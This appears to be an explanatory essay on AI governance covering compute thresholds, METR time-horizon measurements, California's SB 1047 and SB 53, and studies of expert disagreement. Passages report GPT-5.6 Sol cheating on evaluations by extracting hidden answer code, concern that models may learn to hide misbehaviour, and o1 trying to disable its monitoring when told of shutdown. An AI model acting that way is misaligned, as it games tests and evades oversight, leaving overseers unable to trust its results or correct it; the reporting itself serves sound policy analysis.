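The best argument for using training computation as a measure is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. Cloud companies can check the estimate because they bill for chips by the hour. Models trained with more computation also tend to be more capable, though not always. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) therefore supports using a threshold as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. But it projects that by the end of 2028 about 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ operations and 81 will have passed 10²⁶. A regulator with a fixed threshold would have more and more models to examine, including many that were no longer near the frontier.

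In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who has led research at the AI company Cohere, argued more fundamentally that the relationship between computation and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Small models have repeatedly overtaken much larger older ones as developers improved their data and methods. She also thought policymakers overestimated how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. This is a strong objection to treating models below a compute threshold as safe, but a weaker one to using the threshold as a first filter, provided that regulators can also examine a smaller model when they have another reason to worry about it.

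The rule of thumb also covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, often by rewarding correct solutions to problems. The AI Act's preamble counts this later training towards the total computation, but an outsider who knows only the parameters and tokens would leave it out of their estimate.

A developer can also use a large model's answers to train a small one, which is called distillation. Suppose the developer uses the model in the example to train a 30-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens. Training the small model takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the European threshold. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes adding the operations used to train the large model, which would bring the small model's total to about 3.8 × 10²⁵, above the threshold.

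Computation done while people are using a model is even harder to include. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, or 8 × 10¹¹ in this example, so a 1,000-token answer takes 8 × 10¹⁴. If the model first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as many operations and may solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong. The training total is 3.6 × 10²⁵ in both cases. The 2023 proposal for checks by cloud companies explicitly left open how to treat this kind of computation.

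### How long a task can a model finish?

Time horizons measure ability more directly. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It doesn't measure how long the model itself works, which is usually much less.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cyber-security, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task. Success usually becomes less likely as tasks get longer, so METR fits a smooth curve to the results and finds the task lengths at which the predicted success rate is 50 per cent and 80 per cent.

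The choice of success rate makes a large difference. METR estimated a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. At 80 per cent the figure was only a little over three hours, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, which relayed a post by the academic Ethan Mollick. Taking 16 and three hours as exact, the kind of curve METR uses would be roughly

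success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/16)^0.83),

where t is the length of the task in hours. The same curve gives about 68 minutes at 90 per cent and under four minutes at 99 per cent. The last two figures only illustrate the shape of the curve. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, because it would need many more short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, calls a 50 per cent success rate a low bar in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He is right if a company is deciding whether to leave a model to do its accounts. But 50 per cent may be too strict a threshold for a government worried about cyberattacks, because an attacker who can try a hundred times needs to succeed only once.

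The longest tasks also have the weakest human data. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, including 31 that would take a person at least eight hours. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, so METR estimated the times for the rest. The new collection raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and cut one version of GPT-4's by more than half, although neither model had changed. It also shortened the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2024 from about 109 days to 89.

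### One model, three scores

In June 2026, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with its standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR could score such attempts in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
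| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

How a test should score cheating depends on what the government is worried about. An employer who wants honest software should count cheating as failure. A security official might care more about the cheating itself, since a model that can break into its own test may be able to break into other systems. But the 270-hour figure would mislead that official too, because a model can find the answer to a long task without being able to do the task.

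METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication. METR said the review did not change its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

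Time horizons are now used well beyond the people who calculate them. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes investors studying METR's chart and AI companies competing for higher scores. The UN's scientific panel on AI also used time horizons in its July 2026 report. The measure suits the panel's warning about the pace of AI because it puts models from several years on one scale. The panel could learn nothing from it about some of its other subjects, such as medical translation.

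Most of METR's tasks are tidy and can be marked by a computer. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate what models can do in real research. He cites OpenAI data showing that the company's internal horizon at 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations predicted.

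METR has tried to close part of this gap. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, includes results from longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such tasks make the measure more realistic but again require human judgement, which automatic marking had largely avoided.

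### What would a good reading prove?

| Measure | What it makes visible | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic detection threshold | The smallest explosion that a network can tell from an earthquake | What a country could learn from smaller tests, and how much risk of cheating others should accept |
| Training computation | Who is building very large models, before anyone can use them | Better methods, computation during use, and the quality of safeguards |
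| Time horizon | How quickly models are improving at well-defined computer tasks | Untidy work, harm to particular groups, and whether a model will do as it is told |

The seismic threshold came closest to being a success criterion, since negotiators could say what a working system had to detect. But an American panel concluded in 1962 that the Soviet Union could study most of the important principles of nuclear weapons with explosions too small for the proposed network to detect. The network could therefore have met its technical standard while weapons development continued.

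Compute thresholds and time horizons are further from the aims of policy. Even if every developer above 10²⁵ operations notifies the regulator as required, their models may still be unsafe. A shorter time horizon is not an obvious goal either, because many governments want models that can do long tasks, provided people can control them.

Measuring control directly is also difficult, because a model that appears to misbehave less may not be safer. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI could detect worse behaviour. METR said it might become more worried if later models appeared to misbehave much less, since they could have learned to hide it. Outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell whether a model was safer or was hiding more of its misbehaviour.

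## Why did AI scientists give California opposing advice?

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, used a compute threshold to decide which AI developers should have a legal duty to prevent catastrophes. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell wanted Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it. All five are computer scientists and were advising the same government on the same bill, so differences between disciplines can't explain their disagreement.

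### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also applied to versions of those models that were fine-tuned (trained further on extra data) with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Starting in 2027, a state agency could change the operation thresholds.

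The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other comparably grave harms to public safety.

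The bill didn't count harm that came from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so it already contained a version of the marginal-risk test that some of its critics wanted.

Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down and write a safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent it. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. Developers also had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Cloud companies had to identify customers who bought enough computation to train such a model. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computation, or $10 million for a $100 million model,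 and up to 30 per cent for a later violation.

A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve the regulations. The bill reserved seats for experts in weapons, AI safety and critical infrastructure security, but none for an economist or a specialist in discrimination. Legislators had defined much of the problem before any expert joined the board.

### The case for signing

In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), the four professors called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Developers would assess their own risks and would not need a licence. They also would not face strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. The professors admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but thought some catastrophic ones could emerge "within years, rather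 than decades".

The scientists who supported the bill compared AI with aircraft and medicines, which governments and industry had deliberately made safe, and noted that large developers had already promised to take many of the bill's precautions. They wanted a law because they thought competition would tempt companies to break such promises.

The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* said a developer would have to pay for damage only if the harm was critical, the model exceeded the bill's thresholds, a search engine or weaker model could not have served just as well, and the developer had failed to take reasonable care. According to the letter, no existing model was large enough for the bill to apply. Its signatories included Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who later criticised demands for strong evidence before regulation.

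### The case for a veto

In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm ...*, Li (2024) argued that no developer can predict every use of a model, so the threat of liability would make developers defensive. She also objected to the shutdown requirement, which she called a "kill switch", because programmers would hesitate to build on an open model that someone might delete, and students would lose models they needed to study. She called the threshold arbitrary, and she was most alarmed that the bill ignored harms such as bias and deepfakes.

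The kill switch argument was weak, at least against the bill that passed. Developers only had to be able to shut down models and copies they controlled. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, Marcus told Li that the requirement would not apply to open models the developer no longer controlled. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had accepted amendments that limited key requirements in this way.

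Li had a stronger case about the wider burden on open models. Even the final bill required developers to test for the risk that other people would modify a model, for example by removing its safeguards. The law professor Mark Lemley said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that companies that release open code find it essentially impossible to track such changes. A company might therefore have kept its next large model closed, and university laboratories would then have lost the chance to examine it, even if they never trained a model near the threshold themselves.

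An *Open Letter* with 228 signatures also asked Newsom to veto the bill. Many signatories ran or worked for technology companies, but the first three, Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia, were professors at the University of California, Berkeley, where Russell also teaches. Gonzalez wrote that the bill would "kill open-source development of models", which he considered essential to AI safety research. Surya Ganguli of Stanford wanted the state to regulate uses of AI and leave developers free to release open models.

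### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He mainly objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and would apply strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions.

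These reasons did not fully match either group's advice. A law that also covered dangerous small models would have affected more of the start-ups and academics that Li wanted to protect. Newsom said any Californian law had to be based on "empirical evidence and science", but he did not say how much evidence would be enough.

### The working group

The month he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to advise him on what guardrails for generative AI should replace it. Li was one of the bill's best-known critics, Chayes was dean of computing at Berkeley, and Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

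None of the group's 23 members had signed either letter in favour of SB 1047, but Gonzalez, one of its senior advisers, had signed the letter against it. Five of the 24 people who reviewed the draft had signed the academics' letter, including Bengio and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. Another reviewer, Stoica, had signed the request for a veto.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any particular bill. It concentrated on frontier models because the group understood Newsom's request to be about them, and it left out AI's effects on jobs and the environmental impact of data centres. Li, who helped lead the group, had criticised SB 1047 for ignoring bias and deepfakes, but the report also made frontier models its main subject. Newsom's request appears to have influenced the report's scope more than her earlier criticism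 did.

The group also took a broad view of evidence. In medicine, evidence-based policy often prioritises randomised trials. Bommasani and colleagues thought the science of AI was too immature for that, so they also used simulations, adversarial tests and historical cases. They pointed out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage.

They used three main histories:

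- Tobacco companies had research confirming that smoking was harmful while they publicly emphasised doubt. The group concluded that outsiders must be able to see and check what companies know.
- Researchers at ExxonMobil predicted global warming fairly accurately, but the company called such projections speculative in public. The group used this case to argue for independent assessment and for taking simulations seriously.
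- The internet's designers built it for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a student's self-copying program compromised 5 to 10 per cent of connected machines in a day, and many of the weaknesses remained afterwards. The group's lesson was that early design choices are hard to reverse.

The group said it was not suggesting that AI companies had the same motives as tobacco companies. Its choice of histories is a bigger problem, because the danger turned out to be real in all three. Recombinant DNA would have been a useful counterexample, since regulators relaxed the rules after the feared accidents did not happen. The tobacco case is still a good argument for disclosure, which is a relatively small burden if a company's tests find nothing alarming, but it is a weaker argument for blocking a model's release.

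By June 2025 the group had accepted much of the concern behind SB 1047. It reported that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown since its draft in March. In one test, OpenAI's o1 model tried to disable its monitoring 5 per cent of the time when given information suggesting it would be shut down. The group did not think such results showed an immediate danger, but it warned that if those who feared the most extreme risks were right, the harm from inaction would be "extremely high".

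The group mainly recommended more disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and a system for reporting harm. It cited the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gave developers an average of 31 per cent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 per cent for openness about their models' effects. Two members, Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang, had helped create that index. They already had a way to measure secrecy, which may be one reason secrecy became so central to how the group defined the problem.

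| | Supporters of SB 1047 | Opponents of SB 1047 | Working group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | The largest models may soon enable mass harm, and competition discourages precautions | The bill would discourage open models and research without dealing with bias or deepfakes | Developers know far more about their models' risks than governments or the public do |
| Evidence | Expert judgement about future models; companies' safety promises; other regulated industries | Past benefits of open-source software; universities' reliance on open models | Model tests, simulations, historical cases and transparency scores |
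| Success criterion | Developers take reasonable care and do not release models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Researchers and small companies can still build on open models, and rules address harmful uses | Outsiders can check developers' claims, and reports of harm arrive in time to act |

### What returned in SB 53

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law, which took effect in January 2026, keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, whatever a particular model cost to train. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent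 danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

These provisions match the working group's advice on disclosure, whistleblowers and incident reports. The group probably had some influence, since the legislature cited its principles in the new law. But SB 1047 had already included published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, so Wiener did not need the group to suggest them.

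SB 53 left out the shutdown requirement, the compulsory audits, the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, the checks on cloud customers and the Board of Frontier Models. It also provided for less outside scrutiny than the working group had recommended. Large developers must disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. The law also gives no legal protection to independent researchers who test models without a company's permission.

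Russell welcomed the narrower bill when it passed, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. He, Bengio and Hinton also supported SB 813, a separate Californian proposal for independent bodies to verify AI safety. In Fathom's *The Merits of SB 813*, they and other signatories called the bill's framework "evidence-based". Opponents of SB 1047 had similarly asked for regulation "grounded in evidence". Other Californian requirements for 2026 have little to do with catastrophe. Bommasani and colleagues noted that one makes certain providers of generative AI add digital watermarks to their systems' output.

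### What divided the scientists?

Research area explains little of the split among the most prominent scientists. Bengio, Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, but of the three only LeCun asked for a veto. Narrower specialisms may have mattered more at Berkeley, though four professors are too few to show a pattern. Russell directs a centre that studies how to keep AI compatible with human interests, while Stoica, Gonzalez and Zaharia are known for software that helps people train and run models.

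The best-supported explanation is that the scientists disagreed about open models, which both sides discussed directly. Li and Gonzalez thought open models made research and safety work possible. Mozilla (2024) took a similar view in a letter with two other organisations, calling open source one of the clearest ways to reduce risk. In *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) described himself as a lifelong supporter of open source, but gave the example of an open model that people were using to generate child pornography. The developer's terms of use forbade this, but nobody could recall the model. Both sides could have been right about the facts, because an open model can help thousands of researchers and still be impossible to withdraw. The scientists had to decide which of these mattered more.

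Some scientists' positions on the bill matched how fast they expected AI to progress. The four professors thought the next generation of models would make the need for the bill more obvious within a year. House Science Committee Democrats, who opposed the bill, cited a 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo that questioned whether language models gain new abilities suddenly as they grow. But the academics who signed in support of the bill openly disagreed about how fast AI would advance, and they included Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry's claims. Li's article did not argue that progress would be slow.

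Both sides also had ties to interested organisations. LeCun signed the request for a veto as a New York University professor, but he also worked for Meta, which opposed the bill. According to Lovely's critical account of the veto, *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, Li had founded an AI company backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which Fortune (2024) listed among the bill's opponents. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was one of the bill's sponsors, and its sister organisation received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to effective altruism. Wiener's office helped arrange Bengio's article.

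These ties could have influenced the advice, but the evidence doesn't show that they did. Hinton and Li had both worked for Google, as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) points out, but only Li shared the company's opposition to the bill. People may also choose employers, investors and allies who already agree with them. There is a stronger case that such ties should be disclosed. Fortune disclosed Wiener's help with Bengio's article but, according to Lovely, did not mention Li's company.

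Much of the scientists' disagreement was about law and economics rather than computer science. They disagreed about whether start-ups would leave California, what a court would consider reasonable care and whether liability would improve safety or discourage useful work. Politicians still treated the scientists' eminence as a reason to believe them. Senator Scott Wiener's office advertised the support of the two most cited AI researchers of all time, while Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, described Li as "viewed as California's top AI academic". On the legal and economic questions, Newsom could have learned more from specialists in liability and from evidence about how companies had responded to earlier regulation.

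## Do experts from different disciplines measurably disagree?

The computer scientists who divided over California's bill were too few to show how much discipline matters in general. Other researchers have surveyed hundreds of AI experts and sorted thousands of papers. Their results bear on whether people from different fields attend to different risks, estimate the same risk differently, or recommend different policies. These differences are easy to confuse, but one can exist without the others. For example, an economist who studies jobs and an engineer who studies cyberattacks might agree on how likely a serious cyberattack is.

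These studies give fairly good evidence that research communities focus on different risks, but only weak evidence that fields estimate the same risk differently. They hardly test whether fields recommend different policies.

### Who studies which risks?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. They used software to group the papers by topic, then coded the risks and remedies in them. The ethics papers had long dealt with injustice and harms that AI already causes, while the safety papers were mostly about anticipating harm from more capable systems. Both sets of papers also covered transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

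The way Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected the papers probably explains some of this contrast. They took the ethics papers from that field's two main conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they used an earlier collection and added papers from 35 laboratories and various individual researchers, leaving out those that did not focus on AI safety. They might therefore have excluded a safety laboratory's study of biased hiring software. This method was likely to make the two groups look more different than they are, so the overlap is more convincing than the contrast.

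Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then labelled each paper as safety or ethics by its keywords, and each author by their papers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within the same group. If authors had chosen collaborators regardless of topic, the figure would have been about half, because the two groups are similar in size.

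The method itself produces part of this separation. An author's label depends on their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper, so they tend to get the same label. Someone with only safety papers cannot have written with someone with only ethics papers, because at least one of them would then have a paper outside their category.

Other results from the same network suggest a smaller gap. About 51 per cent of authors with two or more papers had worked on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller also found that a chain of five or fewer co-authorships connected 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random. As they emphasise, a few well-connected people hold the two communities together, but this concentration has little to do with safety and ethics in particular. The top 5 per cent of authors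 were on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between the communities, and on 86.4 per cent when the labels were shuffled.

Neither study compared authors by the discipline they trained in, and both computer scientists and philosophers can publish on either side. The results support the claim that research communities attend to different risks, but discipline is only one possible reason people join one community or the other.

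### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they included academics, government policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and people who manage AI risk for banks and other large companies. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

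The survey covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and participants rated the severity only of those in which they claimed expertise. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. If governments and companies took no new precautions, the average estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for dangerous capabilities (21.5 per cent) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21.0 per cent).

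These averages conceal wide disagreement. For dangerous capabilities, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average runs from 16.9 to 26.4 per cent. In all, 120 people claimed expertise in this risk. If they all rated it, the standard deviation between individuals was roughly

(26.4 − 16.9) / (2 × 1.96) × √120 ≈ 27 percentage points.

Suppose half of these people came from one field and, on average, gave a figure ten points higher than the other half. Each half's average would be five points from the overall average, so the share of the variation that goes with field would be

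5² / 27² ≈ 0.03, or 3 per cent.

A ten-point gap between fields would matter to a government that consulted only one of them. But knowing an expert's field would still help very little in predicting that expert's own estimate.

The published results don't show whether participants from different disciplines disagreed. Saeri and colleagues list the participants' gender, region, type of employer and areas of risk expertise, but not their academic disciplines. Risk expertise is a poor substitute for discipline, because the 163 people who claimed to know about AI's lack of transparency could include lawyers as well as programmers. Comparing employers would be difficult too, because only nine participants reported working for frontier AI companies and 12 for governments.

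The Delphi method can also hide differences between fields. Participants' answers may converge after they read each other's reasons, which helps find common ground but makes it harder to tell what each person thought beforehand. The first-round answers are therefore the best place to start looking for the effect of discipline.

Some participants may have been answering different questions. One participant asked whether to judge harm from AI on its own or against what would happen without AI, and gave the example of formulas for estimating kidney function, some of which overestimate it in certain groups. Patients in those groups who need a transplant may not get one, but the alternative might be an expensive blood test that their insurance does not cover. An economist would probably compare the formula with the blood test out of habit, while a doctor might count only the missed transplants,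 so the two could give different ratings even if they agreed on the facts.

### Why did overreliance rank eighth and twentieth?

Saeri and colleagues also asked participants to choose, from all 24 risks, up to three that concerned them most. The answers were mostly similar to the severity ratings. Participants most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent), followed by the concentration of power (23.5 per cent). Overreliance was an exception, ranking eighth as a concern but only 20th by severity. The term covers people who trust or depend on AI too much, for example by becoming emotionally attached to a chatbot or following its advice in a medical emergency.

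Only the 111 of 272 participants who claimed expertise in overreliance were asked to rate its severity, while anyone could choose it as a concern. The results therefore don't necessarily show that people who study overreliance are less worried about it than everyone else. The researchers tentatively suggest that risks outside people's own expertise may have been more salient to them, and that the severity scale may have missed something participants cared about.

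The scale's design gives some support to the second explanation. It described ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, lost privacy and damage to democracy, but not loneliness, lost skills or weaker social ties, even though the survey's own definition of overreliance includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties. A psychologist who expected millions of people to become dependent on chatbots would have had trouble rating that harm on the scale.

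The average severity score also leaves out information that could affect someone's concern. The levels were numbered from 1 to 5. A person who was certain of substantial harm, level 3, would give an average of 3. Another person might think negligible and catastrophic harm equally likely, which gives

(0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 5) = 3.

The second person might well be more worried. Ranks can also exaggerate small differences. The five highest average scores lie between 3.44 and 3.49, so a slight change in the ratings could reorder them.

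The salience explanation would be fairly easy to test. If the 111 people with expertise in overreliance chose it as a top concern about as often as the others did, unfamiliarity would not explain its high rank, and the scale would more likely be at fault.

The same problem affects the whole severity ranking, because different people rated different risks. Only 34 people claimed expertise in environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may be especially worried about whatever they study. If so, part of the difference between two risks' ratings could come from differences between the people who rated them.

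### Subject experts and skilled forecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results appeared in 2023, compared subject experts with superforecasters. Saeri and colleagues cite it for an estimated chance of roughly 3 per cent that AI will cause human extinction this century, and as evidence that experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The later pilot study of a sudden acceleration in AI progress found a gap in the same direction.

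Superforecasters qualify by predicting accurately, whatever they trained in, so comparing them with experts does not measure disagreement between disciplines. Experts may give higher figures because they understand the subject better, or because they were already worried about AI risk when they chose to work on it. Superforecasters may put more weight on how rarely such disasters have happened. The gap alone cannot show which explanation is right, or what a government should do with either figure.

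Estimates from different studies are even harder to compare, because the studies may define catastrophe differently. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasters in tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, far below their own panel's 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities alone. But a catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths in the 2023 tournament, while their survey would count a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody. One person could consistently give a high figure in the survey and a tiny one in the tournament.

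The forecasts for the laboratory trial of novices come closer to testing whether discipline affects estimates, because virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters all answered the same questions. But the differences between the groups could have been due to chance, so even this comparison only weakly supports the claim that experts from different fields estimate the same risk differently.

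### Facts, forecasts or values?

Advisers can also disagree about policy because they hold different values or different beliefs about causes. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of such disagreements in interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast. They used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI from 493 episodes, along with the reasoning behind each. They then compared optimists with pessimists on three topics and recorded where their claims were incompatible. The table shows the share of these disagreements that were about values and the share that were about causes. Most of the rest were about definitions.

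| What the two sides disagreed about | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 6.7% | 33.4% |

The debate about existential risk was less about values than one might expect. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they predict different outcomes. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with defences keeping pace, while Yampolskiy thinks a single failure might be impossible to recover from. Both are computer scientists, so a difference in discipline does not explain their disagreement.

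Values appeared to matter more when the guests discussed relationships. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a chatbot company, argued that chatbots can make people less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the measured benefits, but he thought human contact was preferable. More data on loneliness would not settle their disagreement. This part of the study is less certain because it drew on far fewer conclusions, and the larger role of values was not statistically significant.

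Koçak and colleagues did not compare guests from different fields. They accounted for profession when analysing how many claims supported each conclusion, but not when analysing why people disagreed. Their finding doesn't rule out an effect of discipline, since students in any field learn what tends to cause what. An economist may expect new jobs to replace old ones because that is how economists explain the effects of earlier technologies.

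The podcast is also an unusual sample, because its host chose the guests and it focuses on science and technology. The language models had to fill in many unstated assumptions, including 42.5 per cent of the value judgements. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning they checked. This result is more reassuring about how the models extracted the arguments than about how they compared thousands of pairs.

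### From a risk to a policy

People who expect the same harm can still want different policies. In the podcast interviews, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs. Altman thought the change would make society richer and was no cause for concern, while Dalio wanted governments to treat it as an emergency. They disagreed partly about whether the gains would spread without new policies, and partly about what society owes to people who lose from a change that benefits most others. Employment forecasts can't settle the second question.

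The Delphi survey found considerable agreement about who should act. Participants gave developers of general-purpose AI median responsibility scores of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as highly. But experts who agree that a regulator is responsible may still disagree about whether it should ban a product, require insurance or publish test results.

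MIT presents stronger controls, enforceable rules and international coordination as implications that the experts point to. But the researchers did not ask the experts which measures would work or which ones governments should adopt. The experts' ratings may well justify such policies, but that conclusion is mainly the researchers' own.

So these studies provide almost no support for the claim that experts from different disciplines recommend different policies. To test it, researchers would have to give experts from several disciplines the same list of policies, with the same costs, and ask them to choose.

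### People choose their fields

Even a clear difference between fields would not show that training had caused it. Suppose that half of 1,000 students are worried about AI. Of the worried students, 60 per cent go into AI safety, and of the others, 20 per cent do. AI safety then has 300 worried members and 100 who are not worried, so the share who are worried is

300 / 400 = 75 per cent.

Of the 600 students who chose something else, 200 (33 per cent) are worried. A survey would find a gap of 42 percentage points between the fields, even though nobody had changed their mind.

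Several kinds of selection affected the Delphi survey. Participants needed at least two years' work on AI risk or at least three substantial contributions to research on it, and 269 of the 272 met the first condition. Someone who thinks the whole subject is exaggerated is unlikely to have spent two years on it. Some participants nominated themselves, and colleagues suggested others.

Many of the people the researchers approached also never took part. They could track two of their four recruitment channels, through which they invited 826 experts, and 163 completed the survey. Suppose, for illustration, that 98 of those 163 were deeply worried, or 60 per cent. If none of the other 663 were worried, the true share among everyone invited would be

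98 / 826 ≈ 12 per cent,

and if all of them were, it would be about 92 per cent. The truth probably lies well inside that range, but the answers of the people who took part can't show where.

Selection also affects the studies of papers and podcasts. Conferences choose whom to accept, laboratories choose whom to hire, and podcast hosts may prefer guests with striking opinions. Each choice can strengthen the link between a person's field and their views before researchers measure it.

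Why disciplines disagree may matter less to a minister choosing a panel than to a researcher. If economists do worry less than AI safety researchers about loss of control, replacing an economist with a safety researcher will probably change the advice, whether or not economics courses produced the difference. The cause matters more if the minister hopes to correct the advice by briefing the same people on another field's methods. The briefing might help if their training led them to overlook something, but it would probably do much less if they chose their field because of what they already believed.

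## How much of the framing comes from governments, funders and companies?

A minister who replaces an economist with a safety researcher may change the advice even if no one's views have changed. Governments can also change it by rewriting an advisory body's task, renaming the body, moving it to another department or deciding which of its findings to publish. Private donors pay for some of the research that advisers use, and companies own the models that government scientists want to test. Any of these influences could produce what looks like a disagreement between disciplines. The most useful cases for separating them from the effects of discipline are those in which one influence changed while the advisers' fields stayed much the same.

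### Two letters, six weeks apart

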